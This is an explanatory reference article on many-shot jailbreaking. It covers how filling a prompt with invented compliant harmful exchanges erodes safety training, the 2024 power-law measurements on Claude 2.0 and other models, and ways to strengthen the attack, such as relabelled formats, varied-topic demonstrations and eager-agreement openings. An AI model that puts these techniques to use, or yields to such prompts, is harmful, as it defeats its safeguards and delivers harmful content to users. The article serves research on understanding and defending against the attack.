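# Many-shot jailbreaking and what in-context learning explains about long-prompt attacks

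## How language models learn from their prompts, and how an attack is measured

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is any prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real harmful request at the end. The more invented exchanges the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, made the attack public in a 2024 post, *Many-shot jailbreaking*. The research paper behind the post, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, reported that the effect follows a power law, a simple mathematical curve, and that models' performance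 on harmless tasks learned from examples in the prompt follows the same kind of curve.

### Prediction and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To produce an answer, the software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which is called pretraining. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed and only the input text changes.

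The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can process at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the text the model was trained on. In a conversation, each new request includes all the earlier messages as well as the latest one, and the model generates its reply from all of them. The model's own previous answers are part of the text in the window, just like the user's questions.

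OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, had a context window of 2,048 tokens. At the start of 2023 a typical window was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and by April 2024 some models accepted a million or more. Google's *What is a long context window?* describes an increase from 32,000 tokens in earlier Gemini models to a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also reports successful tests at 10 million tokens, but only in research. Commercial windows have since levelled off near one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists one million.

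### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt reads "banana → yellow, grass → green, blood → red, sky →". A capable model will very probably continue with "blue". The prompt contains no instruction to name colours, but the three completed pairs are enough for the model to pick up the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means that a model learns a task or pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights. Each completed pair is a demonstration, or shot, and a prompt with n of them is an n-shot prompt.

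The term became common after Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They gave the model as many demonstrations as its context window would hold, typically 10 to 100, on tasks such as translation, arithmetic and correcting English grammar. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with the full set of demonstrations. Larger models generally gained more from demonstrations than smaller ones did.

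Brown and colleagues left open what "learning" means here. A model might learn a new task from scratch as it reads the prompt, or it might recognise a task it had already met in pretraining. The distinction matters for the attack because a model that complies after a hundred harmful demonstrations may have learned something from them, or they may only have led it to do something it could already do. The attention, Bayesian and linear-attention theories covered later in this reference describe the process in different ways.

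Longer context windows let researchers try far more demonstrations on ordinary tasks. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) traces this work from experiments with 2,000 demonstrations to prompts of up to a million tokens, and describes the gains in performance as consistent. Developers therefore have good reason to want the capacity that the attack exploits.

### Safety training and why a prompt can pull against it

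A pretrained model can continue both harmful and harmless text. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They may show it examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why a prompt can still get around this training.

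One is what they call competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. In pretraining text, for example, an answer that opens with eager agreement seldom turns into a refusal, so a prompt that gets the model to open that way makes refusal unlikely. When the researchers replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, which is fair evidence that the eager opening had caused the model to comply.

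Their other explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. Large models can read requests in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, presumably because such strings occur in pretraining data. Safety training probably included few or none, so a model can understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it.

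Both explanations plausibly extend to a prompt that holds a hundred compliant exchanges. A refusal would be an odd continuation of such a text, and safety training on short conversations may not have covered anything like it. But Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt did not let their attackers alter the message history, so their experiments cannot confirm this. More generally, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks as insufficiently understood.

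### The attack and its short-prompt forerunners

In many-shot jailbreaking, the demonstrations are dozens to hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, written as an earlier conversation between a user and the model that never took place. The attacker adds the real request at the end and sends everything as a single prompt. Anthropic, which tested up to 256 of these invented exchanges, says the model will probably still refuse if the prompt contains only a handful.

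This plain version of the attack needs an interface that lets the sender write the assistant's side of the conversation. Programming interfaces for developers can allow this because the sender supplies the conversation history with each request. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not accept invented histories.

Two papers from 2023 had already used misleading or harmful demonstrations in short prompts. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) lists "few-shot hacking" among its jailbreak techniques. In the paper's example, the model must label sentences as positive or negative, and the attacker supplies demonstrations with the labels swapped. This only loosely resembles many-shot jailbreaking, since it contains no dialogue in which an assistant complies with harmful requests and works by changing what the task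 appears to be.

The closer forerunner is the "In-Context Attack" of Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*. They placed 1 to 20 demonstrations, each a harmful question with a compliant answer, before a new harmful request, which could be on a different subject. On AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful requests, GPT-4 complied with none of them after one demonstration, 1% after five, 46% after ten and 81% after twenty. Three smaller open models were limited by their 4,096-token windows. Two could fit 15 demonstrations, and Llama 2, whose standing instructions took up much of the space, could fit 10. Anil and colleagues later used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens on harmful requests.

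### Two ways to measure an attack

Each of those percentages is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, as judged by a classifier or a person. The rate depends on the judge and on the requests. Wei, Wang and colleagues searched answers for stock refusal phrases, ran a second language model as a judge, and had people settle the disagreements. Anil and colleagues used Claude 2.0 as a classifier and found it about 98% accurate on 2,000 answers they had labelled by hand. An error rate near 2% hardly affects a measured success rate of 60%, but it could account for all of a measured rate of 0.5%.

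A success rate also misses progress that is too small to produce a successful attack. On requests about illegal or regulated goods, Anil and colleagues measured 0% for prompts with one, two, four and eight demonstrations, then 0.39% at sixteen and 11.72% at thirty-two. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the first eight demonstrations had no effect.

The alternative is to look at the probabilities directly. Researchers fix a particular harmful answer in advance and have the model compute how probable that answer is, whether or not the model would ever produce it. They then take the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of that probability, and average it over many requests and many sets of demonstrations. In symbols,

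NLL = average of −log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*),

where the q's and a's are the questions and answers of the n demonstrations, q* is the final request and a* is the harmful answer to it. A lower NLL means a likelier harmful answer. An NLL of zero would mean certainty.

An attack can become a thousand times more effective without changing its measured success rate. Suppose a model's harmful answer to a request is a single word, and added demonstrations raise the probability of that word from one in a million to one in a thousand. The NLL, using natural logarithms, falls from 13.8 to 6.9. If the success rate is measured by putting 256 such requests to the model once each, it will almost certainly be zero before the demonstrations are added, and there is still about a 77% chance (0.999^256) that it will be zero afterward.

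The NLL also has limits. It measures how unlikely one exact wording is, and it sums over all the tokens of the answer, so a paragraph-long answer has a far higher NLL than a one-word answer. Anil and colleagues report values in the hundreds for the long answers in their harmful-request tests. An NLL of 500 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10²¹⁷, yet a model with that score may comply quite often with different wording. For long answers, the trend in NLL is informative, but nobody can convert its level into a rate of compliance. The conversion is much more direct for the yes-or-no questions they also used. Outsiders also need access to the model's probabilities, which some companies withhold. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models for this reason.

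### Reading a power law

The curve that Anil and colleagues fitted to their measurements has the form

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K,

where n is the number of demonstrations. The exponent α sets how fast added demonstrations take effect. C sets the height of the curve, or how unlikely the harmful answer is with few demonstrations, and K is a floor that the NLL approaches however long the prompt becomes. The table works this out for invented values, C = 8 and α = 0.5, again with one-word answers so that each NLL translates into a probability.

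| Demonstrations (n) | NLL if K = 0 | Probability of harmful answer | NLL if K = 1 | Probability of harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 9 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 3 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1.5 | 22.3% |

With K at zero, every fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the NLL. Researchers plot such data on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 4 is as wide as the step from 64 to 256. On these axes the first NLL column becomes a straight line with slope −α, because taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α·log n. The probabilities beside that column seem to rise suddenly between 4 and 64 demonstrations, although the same formula applies throughout.

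If K is above zero, the line flattens out. In the last two columns, the NLL can never fall below 1, so the probability can never exceed 36.8%, even with an unlimited context window. A defence that raised K far enough would therefore keep the probability low at every prompt length.

Changes to C and α have very different effects. In the example with K at zero, the NLL reaches 1 at 64 demonstrations. Doubling C raises the line without changing its slope, and the attacker then needs 256 demonstrations to reach the same NLL. Halving α to 0.25 instead makes the line less steep, and the attacker needs 4,096. Researchers who compare defences therefore ask whether a defence changed the intercept, which C sets, or the slope, which α sets.

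A straight line can also be extrapolated. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) extends the fitted line to estimate how a model would respond to more demonstrations than its context window can hold. The estimates assume that the line stays straight beyond the last measurement. If it instead levels off at a floor too low to show up in short prompts, the estimates will make the model seem less safe than it is.

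### Adversarial examples for image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, and an adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. The perturbation budget is the limit on the size of the alteration or on the number of pixels the attacker may change. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt note that adversarial examples aim to cause errors, while jailbreaks aim to draw out something the model can do but has been trained to withhold.

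## The 2024 experiments that found the power law

Anil and colleagues circulated their paper in April 2024 and published a revised version with long appendices at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They attacked five models, all released in 2023: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), and Mistral 7B. Their results are for those models, not the ones on sale in late 2026. The Claude results may have been out of date from the start, because Anthropic's systems already had some protections when Anil and colleagues announced the attack.

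### Three test settings

The setting closest to real misuse used requests that break AI companies' published usage policies. The researchers used a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, to write about 10,000 such requests and compliant answers. They checked 200 requests in each category by hand. The results cover four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods.

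A second setting used yes-or-no personality questions about whether the model agrees with a statement. An answer counted as harmful if it fit a trait such as psychopathy, narcissism or a belief that the ends justify the means. The third setting used 568 harmless questions that people had written for an unrelated purpose (one is about Cantonese opera). The team filled the prompt with exchanges in which the assistant replies with insults, and the attack succeeded if the model also insulted the user.

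Claude 2.0 gave insulting answers more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the harmful answer nearly every time once the prompt contained about 128 demonstrations.

The psychopathy questions are the only test that the paper reports for all five models. Most of the other experiments used only Claude 2.0. The evidence that the attack works across developers therefore comes from one-word questionnaire answers, which are harmless and which a model can match by picking up a simple labelling rule. It is reasonable to expect that the other four models would also have given dangerous instructions after enough demonstrations, but these experiments did not test that.

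### How often Claude 2.0 complied

Anil and colleagues report the percentage of harmful answers to the misuse requests at each prompt length. The longest prompts had 205 demonstrations and nearly 70,000 tokens.

| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.39% | 1.17% | 5.86% | 18.36% | 36.72% | 51.17% | 72.66% |
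| Discrimination | 0.78% | 0.78% | 0.39% | 0.78% | 1.95% | 8.20% | 33.20% | 64.45% | 67.58% |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 11.72% | 31.25% | 39.84% | 57.42% |
| Violent or hateful content | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 3.91% | 13.67% | 28.91% | 39.06% |

Each entry is a percentage of 256 requests, so 0.39% is one request. At 8 demonstrations or fewer, none of the rates can be distinguished from classifier errors. From 32 demonstrations onward, the rates rise in every category and are still rising at the longest prompts.

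The researchers made shorter prompts by cutting demonstrations from the front of the longest one, so the final request and the exchanges just before it stayed the same. A rise in the attack's success from one length to the next therefore can't come from an easier set of questions.

The paper has no error bars. In the checklist that NeurIPS requires, the researchers explain that, with a fixed budget, they preferred to show the same trend on many datasets. With 256 requests, the margin of error on the 72.66% figure is roughly 5.5 percentage points either way. That is small compared with the rise from under 1%, but large enough that the gap between deception and discrimination at 205 demonstrations could be due to chance. Outsiders cannot rerun the experiments exactly, because the code, the data and some of the models are proprietary.

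### A second run on public requests

Part of the team repeated the attack on Claude 2.0 with separately written code and public requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark that provides harmful requests and a standard procedure for scoring attacks. They used its 200 "standard" requests, which cover areas such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment. For demonstrations, they used compliant answers that other models had given during the benchmark's own tests.

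With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests, compared with 0% when asking directly. The best earlier result on the same requests was 2%, which *HarmBench* reports for two automated attacks, PAIR and TAP. Both use a second language model to keep rewording a request until the target complies. When Anil and colleagues combined the demonstrations with prompts from other attacks, the success rate rose to about 40%. Taking demonstrations from the same category as the final request also helped, mostly when the prompt contained few demonstrations.

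The team scored its answers with GPT-4, while the 2% comes from the benchmark's own classifier. The two agreed on 91% of a large sample, and where they disagreed, the benchmark's classifier was usually the one that labeled an answer harmful, so the 31% might have been somewhat higher under the benchmark's scoring. The 2% might also be too low, because the benchmark's developers had replaced the closed models that some earlier attacks relied on with Mixtral, a cheaper open model, and acknowledged that this could weaken those attacks. Neither difference is enough to explain a fifteenfold gap, but the exact ratio is not very reliable.

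Anthropic's interface also had filters that users could not turn off, so the results for Claude measure the model and its filters together, as the benchmark's developers point out. The second run used new code and new requests, but the same research team ran it, and they call it an "unofficial attempt" at replication.

### What the power law describes

Anil and colleagues fitted the formula expected NLL = C·n^(−α) + K, which describes the results in all three settings. To measure the curve efficiently, they scored every answer in the prompt, since each is itself a harmful answer preceded by some number of demonstrations. One pass through a 128-shot prompt gives the NLL of 128 answers, the first with no demonstrations before it and the last with 127. They then moved one exchange along the list and repeated the process. Points at different values of n rest on mostly the same answers, so the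 curves are smoother than they would be with fresh answers for each point.

The NLL follows the power law. The paper's abstract uses the word "effectiveness" instead, which is easy to misread as the success rate. A success rate could not keep rising as a power of n, because it would pass 100%.

For one-word answers it is possible to work out what the probability does instead. If K is zero, and if every request has the same NLL, the probability of the harmful answer is

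P = exp(−C·n^(−α)).

This is an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of n. It stays near zero while the NLL is large, rises fastest where the NLL equals 1 (a probability of about 37%), and levels off as it approaches 100%. The jump in Claude 2.0's success rates after 16 or 32 demonstrations is therefore compatible with a steady fall in NLL.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) later found the same S-shape in newer models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, they repeated the personality tests on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, with 1,000 questions for each trait. The probability of the harmful answer changed slowly at first, then quickly around 50%, then flattened, all within 128 demonstrations. They also tested two other open models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

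When some requests are easy and others are hard, the average NLL does not determine the success rate, even for one-word answers. Suppose the model gives the harmful answer to one request with probability 90% and to another with probability one in a million. Across the two requests, it complies about 45% of the time. The two NLLs are 0.1 and 13.8, and their average, about 7, corresponds to a probability of only 0.1%. A few requests that the model almost never answers can keep the average NLL high even when the attack works on most of the rest.

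The floor K must be above zero for the misuse requests, because even a fully compliant model cannot predict the exact wording of a long answer. The same instructions can be written in many ways, and the average NLL can never fall below the entropy of the answers, which measures how much their wording varies. A high K on these requests is therefore no sign that the model is withholding anything. K can be close to zero for yes-or-no questions, where the trait and the question determine the answer.

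### How many demonstrations an attacker needs

With K at zero, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to a target value T is

n = (C/T)^(1/α).

Doubling C multiplies this number by 2^(1/α), so the effect depends heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent α | Effect of doubling C on the demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 0.25 | 16 times as many |
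| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many |

If α = 0.1, C = 1.5 and the target NLL is 1, the attacker needs 1.5^10, or about 58, demonstrations. If safety training doubles C to 3, the attacker needs 3^10, or 59,049. At roughly 340 tokens per demonstration, the average in the longest prompts in the misuse tests, these would take up about 20 million tokens, some twenty times what commercial models accept.

Exponents this small may be realistic. In the plots for the misuse requests, the NLL of all four categories stays roughly between 400 and 560 as the number of demonstrations goes from 1 to 64. A straight line that dropped across that entire range would have an exponent of only about 0.1. The true α could be larger, since K is certainly not zero for these answers and a floor makes a curve look flatter. The curves for the personality questions are much steeper, with the NLL falling by several powers of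 ten.

Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept brings an "exponential increase" in the number of demonstrations needed. That is correct if the intercept means log C, the height of the line on log-log axes. The number grows as a power of C, C^(1/α). Raising C gives a good deal of protection to a model with a small exponent and a limited context window.

But the same arithmetic also helps an attacker. At α = 0.1, any trick that lowers C by 10% cuts the demonstrations needed by about 65%. The researchers found that the attack was more successful at all lengths when every demonstration included a prompt that pushes the model to open with eager agreement. This is why they doubt that a defence that changes only the intercept will last. Their attempts at such defences, using fine-tuning and warnings in the prompt, are covered later in this reference.

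### The curve with few or no demonstrations

The formula fails when the prompt contains no demonstrations. As n goes to zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, which implies an infinite NLL and therefore zero probability of a harmful answer. Real models give every answer a nonzero probability.

The paper describes the intercept as the likelihood of a harmful answer with zero demonstrations, but strictly it is the value with one. A log-log plot cannot show n = 0, and the line crosses the vertical axis where log n = 0, which is n = 1. The formula gives C + K at that point. The difference hardly matters if the model's behavior changes little between zero demonstrations and one. It could matter when researchers use the intercept to judge how well safety training works on ordinary requests, which contain no demonstrations.

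In an appendix, Anil and colleagues offer a repair that they call the bounded power law:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K.

The new constant, n_c, is a number of demonstrations. With no demonstrations in the prompt, the NLL is C + K, which is finite, so C now describes the model before the attack begins. When n is much larger than n_c, the 1 inside the brackets becomes negligible and the ordinary power law returns with the same exponent. The curve bends between these two extremes. For example, with C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 and n_c = 4, the NLL starts at 8 and falls to 5.7 after four demonstrations, 4 after 12, 2 after 60 and 1 after 252.

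This matches the original data, in which the five models' curves on the psychopathy questions became straight only after enough demonstrations. The researchers tried the bounded version on the same questions with several sizes of an older model family, and it fitted well even where the prompts held few demonstrations. They concede that it may fit better simply because it has one more adjustable number.

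Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, later gave some support to that worry. They trained small models from scratch on artificial text, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 11.4% of the average value for the bounded law and 6.2% for the plain power law. The simpler formula may therefore be better for forecasting how a model will respond to much longer prompts, although a result from toy models is only weak evidence about commercial ones.

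### Changes of format and topic

Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on its repeated "user" and "assistant" labels, which a developer might try to detect. On the insult test, they swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". Each change moved the power law's intercept but left its slope about the same. The altered formats even seemed to make the attack somewhat more effective, possibly because safety training had used the standard labels and the new ones were unfamiliar. A filter that blocks the standard format would therefore do little to stop an attacker who can switch to another.

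The subject of the requests also had little effect on the slope. The curves for the four misuse categories, which cover topics as different as drug sales and hate speech, have similar exponents.

Matching the topic of the demonstrations to the final request matters more. An attacker who lacks some piece of dangerous knowledge can't write demonstrations that contain it, so the researchers tested whether demonstrations on other subjects would work. For final requests about deception, the attack failed when all the demonstrations came from the discrimination category, but drawing them from every category except deception worked as well as using deception examples. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough prompt could become a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for any request.

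In the appendix, the researchers repeated the test for each of the four categories, always leaving out the category of the final request. In most of them the attack lost some of its effectiveness, though it still improved steadily as they added demonstrations. Deception, the example in the main text, is a favourable case. In general, varied demonstrations still work on a new topic, though less effectively, and narrow ones may not work on it at all.

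This pattern hints at what the model learns from the examples. A model that had learned only to answer questions about discrimination would behave as Claude 2.0 did with the narrow prompt. Varied examples rule out that kind of narrow lesson and leave a broader one, that this assistant answers everything. However, the topic results are reported as success rates rather than NLL curves, so they can't show whether a mismatch changes the slope or only the intercept. That question is more important for an attacker with a very long context window.

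### Larger models

Anil and colleagues found that only model size changed the slope. They compared versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each. Larger versions had larger exponents, and the attack needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of success. The researchers call this worrying because the most capable models would also be the easiest to attack with a long prompt. In the April preprint, they wrote that the attack "tends to be" more effective on larger models, but they softened this to "often" in the published version.

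An appendix to the same paper points in a different direction. It proposes a double scaling law, which predicts the NLL from the number of demonstrations n and the number of parameters N together:

NLL = C_n·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N).

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor. The second term replaces K and shrinks as the model grows, so a larger model starts and ends lower. It does not learn faster from its prompt, because the exponent α_n is the same for every size. The researchers report a precise fit on two harmless datasets, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters.

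Part of the conflict may come from the curve fitting. On log-log axes, the slope at any point is α multiplied by (NLL − K)/NLL, so a high floor K makes a curve look flatter than its exponent implies. Suppose a small and a large model both have C = 8 and α = 0.5, but the small one has a floor of 4 and the large one has none. Between 4 and 16 demonstrations, the small model's NLL falls from 8 to 6 and the large model's from 4 to 2. Someone who drew straight lines through these points would report exponents of 0.21 and 0.5 and conclude that the large model learns faster.

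That can't be the whole explanation, because the double law fails on the psychopathy questions, the only harmful dataset on which the researchers report trying it. For attacks, then, the evidence favours an exponent that grows with model size, at least within two families of Anthropic models from 2023 and earlier. For harmless tasks, whether it grows seems to depend on the dataset. Neither result supports a firm forecast for today's models, which differ from these in much more than parameter count.

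### Harmless tasks and the same kind of curve

Anil and colleagues suspected that the attack works through the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. To test this, they measured how the NLL of correct answers changed with the number of demonstrations on six datasets that have nothing to do with harm:

- LogiQA, which tests logical reasoning
- TruthfulQA
- Winogrande, in which the model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to
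- TriviaQA
- CommonsenseQA
- CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known people and things

All six gave approximate power laws. The researchers call this "some evidence" that the mechanisms are related, which is fair. A shared mechanism would have looked unlikely if the harmless curves had been power laws while the attack had a sharp threshold, or the reverse.

Still, the harmless and harmful results match only loosely. The harmless tests used the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0, before any fine-tuning, while the attacks targeted the safety-trained version. Both sets of curves follow power laws, but the researchers do not argue that they share the same exponents.

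Longer prompts also do not help with every harmless task in the same way. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) covers eleven open models with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. Their scores on classification tasks rose steadily with more examples, but their gains on summarization slowed. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini improved by only about 1.8% between 8 and 512 examples and got worse between 64 and 512, while GPT-5-mini improved by about 4.7%. These studies measured scores and accuracy, which can stay flat while the NLL falls, so they do not directly contradict the power law, but they make it hard to call the curve for harmless tasks universal.

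A larger difficulty is that different processes can produce a power law. Anil and colleagues describe a simple attention mechanism that does so, which the next section works through. Averaging can also produce one. Suppose that each request's NLL falls exponentially, not as a power law, as demonstrations are added, at a speed that varies from request to request. If the speeds follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like shape with a longer tail on one side, the average over all requests is exactly the bounded power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents a similar effect for repeated attempts at the same problem, where exponential curves for single problems combine into a power law. Anil and colleagues publish averages, so their plots cannot rule out this explanation.

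Other formulas fit the data about as well as the power law. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to learning curves from seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, on tasks that included personality questions and a many-shot attack of their own. The formulas were the plain power law, the bounded power law, an S-shaped logistic curve and a formula derived from Bayesian reasoning. Average errors ranged only from 16.0% to 16.8% of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Since formulas with different origins fit about equally well, a good fit to one of them is weak evidence about what goes on inside the model.

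The results on model size add a second parallel between the attack and in-context learning. Anil and colleagues note that larger models tend to learn better from prompts, at least on some tasks, and that an attack relying on this ability should work better on larger models, as theirs often did. Two parallels make a shared mechanism more plausible than one, but both are correlations. A shared mechanism would matter in practice because it could make it hard for developers to disable the attack without damaging ordinary learning from examples.

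## A one-head attention model that yields a power law

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues show that a simple mechanism could produce power laws in both many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning. Their "toy model" is a mathematical sketch of a language model in which one component averages information from all the demonstrations. As the prompt gets longer, the average stabilizes and the attack's expected success rate approaches a limit. The gap to that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1.

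### Attention heads, induction heads and task vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. For each token, a head scores that token and all earlier ones, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

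Some heads have a recognisable function. An induction head, for example, continues repeated text. If the current token appeared earlier in the prompt, the head copies the token that followed it there. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the identity of the one before it.

Researchers have also found that models compress the demonstrations in a prompt into a vector that represents the task. When researchers copy this task vector into a model as it processes a prompt with no demonstrations, the model often performs the task. Function vectors are similar but are built from the outputs of particular attention heads. The first studies of both kinds of vector used only about ten demonstrations.

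### Averaging the demonstrations

The toy model works in three stages. Early layers gather the information in each demonstration onto its last token, so in "banana → yellow" the vector for "yellow" represents the whole pair. In a middle layer, one attention head gives equal weight to the last token of every demonstration and writes the average onto a token in the final question. The remaining layers work out an answer using only the question and this average. An induction head that continues "a a a a" is a special case.

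Anil and colleagues treat the demonstrations as random draws from a large pool and keep the final question fixed. Let vᵢ be what the head copies from demonstration i, and let v be the average over the whole pool. The head's output is

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n.

By the central limit theorem, the typical distance between hₙ and v shrinks as 1/√n. The sampling error of an opinion poll shrinks at the same rate, so a pollster needs four times as many respondents to halve it.

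The probability that the attack succeeds is some smooth function f of the head's output. Near v, a Taylor expansion approximates f by a straight line plus a curved correction. If the output is a single number instead of a vector, this gives

f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f′(v)·(hₙ − v) + ½·f″(v)·(hₙ − v)².

In the middle term, prompts that overshoot v cancel those that undershoot it, so the average over many prompts is zero. The squared error in the last term is never negative and cannot cancel. Its average is s²/n, where s² is the variance of the individual summaries, so

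average success probability ≈ f(v) + f″(v)·s²/(2n).

The paper's version lacks the factor of one half, which affects the size of the gap but not the exponent.

As an invented example, suppose the limit f(v) is 90% and an error of d in the head's output changes the probability to 0.9 + 0.1d − 0.05d². Each demonstration's summary is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. With one demonstration, the success probability is 90% in half of the prompts and 50% in the other half, which averages to 70%.

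| Demonstrations (n) | Typical error of the head's output | Gap to the limit (percentage points) | Average success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 70% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 85% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 88.75% |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 89.69% |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 89.92% |

Each fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the error and divides the gap by four.

The success rate rises here because f bends downward at v. If f bent upward, the average would start above the limit and fall toward it. If f has the S-shape of a logistic function and the errors are symmetrical, the average success rate on any request always lies between 50% and its limit. Sampling error alone therefore could not raise the rate from below 1% to 73%, as happened with Claude 2.0 on deception requests. Such a rise requires the centre of the head's output to move as the prompt grows.

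### Fading attention to the start of the prompt

The appendix includes a second source of 1/n that does move the centre. Prompts begin with a start-of-sequence token, a marker that carries no content. Because softmax weights must add up to 1, a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and much of it often goes to this token. If the start token gets w times the weight of one demonstration, its share of the head's attention is

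w/(n + w).

For w = 8, the start token gets 89% of the attention with one demonstration, 50% with eight, 11% with 64 and 3% with 256. The rest goes to the demonstrations, so as demonstrations are added, the head's output moves from what it copies from the start token toward v.

This error has the same direction in every prompt, so the middle term of the expansion no longer cancels. The gap again shrinks as 1/n once n is much larger than w. Unlike sampling error, this effect does not depend on differences between demonstrations, so it would occur even if the prompt repeated a single exchange.

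The share also equals (1 + n/w)^(−1), which is the bounded power law from the previous section with an exponent of 1 and w in place of n_c. Fading attention to the start token is therefore one possible reason the measured curves are flatter when the prompt holds few demonstrations.

### From probability to NLL

The derivation is for the probability of success, but the measured law is for the NLL. If the probability falls short of its limit p by a small amount g, the NLL exceeds its own limit by about g/p, so a gap in probability proportional to 1/n produces a gap in NLL that is also proportional to 1/n. In the example above, the NLL of the average probability is 0.119 at 16 demonstrations and 0.105 in the limit, a difference of 0.014, which is approximately g/p = 0.0125/0.9.

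This step fails if the limiting probability is zero, because the NLL then grows without bound. It is also accurate only when g is much smaller than p, which is hard to satisfy for long answers because their exact wording always has a tiny probability. Applying the Taylor expansion to the NLL itself avoids this difficulty and still gives an exponent of 1. It also matches the experiments better, since they averaged the NLL over prompts.

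Other measures can change the exponent. If researchers scored the model by the squared distance between its probability and 100%, and the limit was close to 100%, the exponent would be 2.

### The predicted exponent and the measured curves

In the toy model, the exponent is the same for all tasks and models, and only the constants can differ. The measured slopes only partly fit this. They hardly depend on the format or subject of the demonstrations, but they vary with model size and range from about 0.1 on the misuse requests to much higher values on the personality questions. Any fall by more than a factor of about 100 between 1 and 128 demonstrations requires a slope above 1.

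A high floor could make an exponent of 1 look like 0.1, but half of the drop from one demonstration to the floor would then come with the second demonstration, and seven-eighths of it by the eighth.

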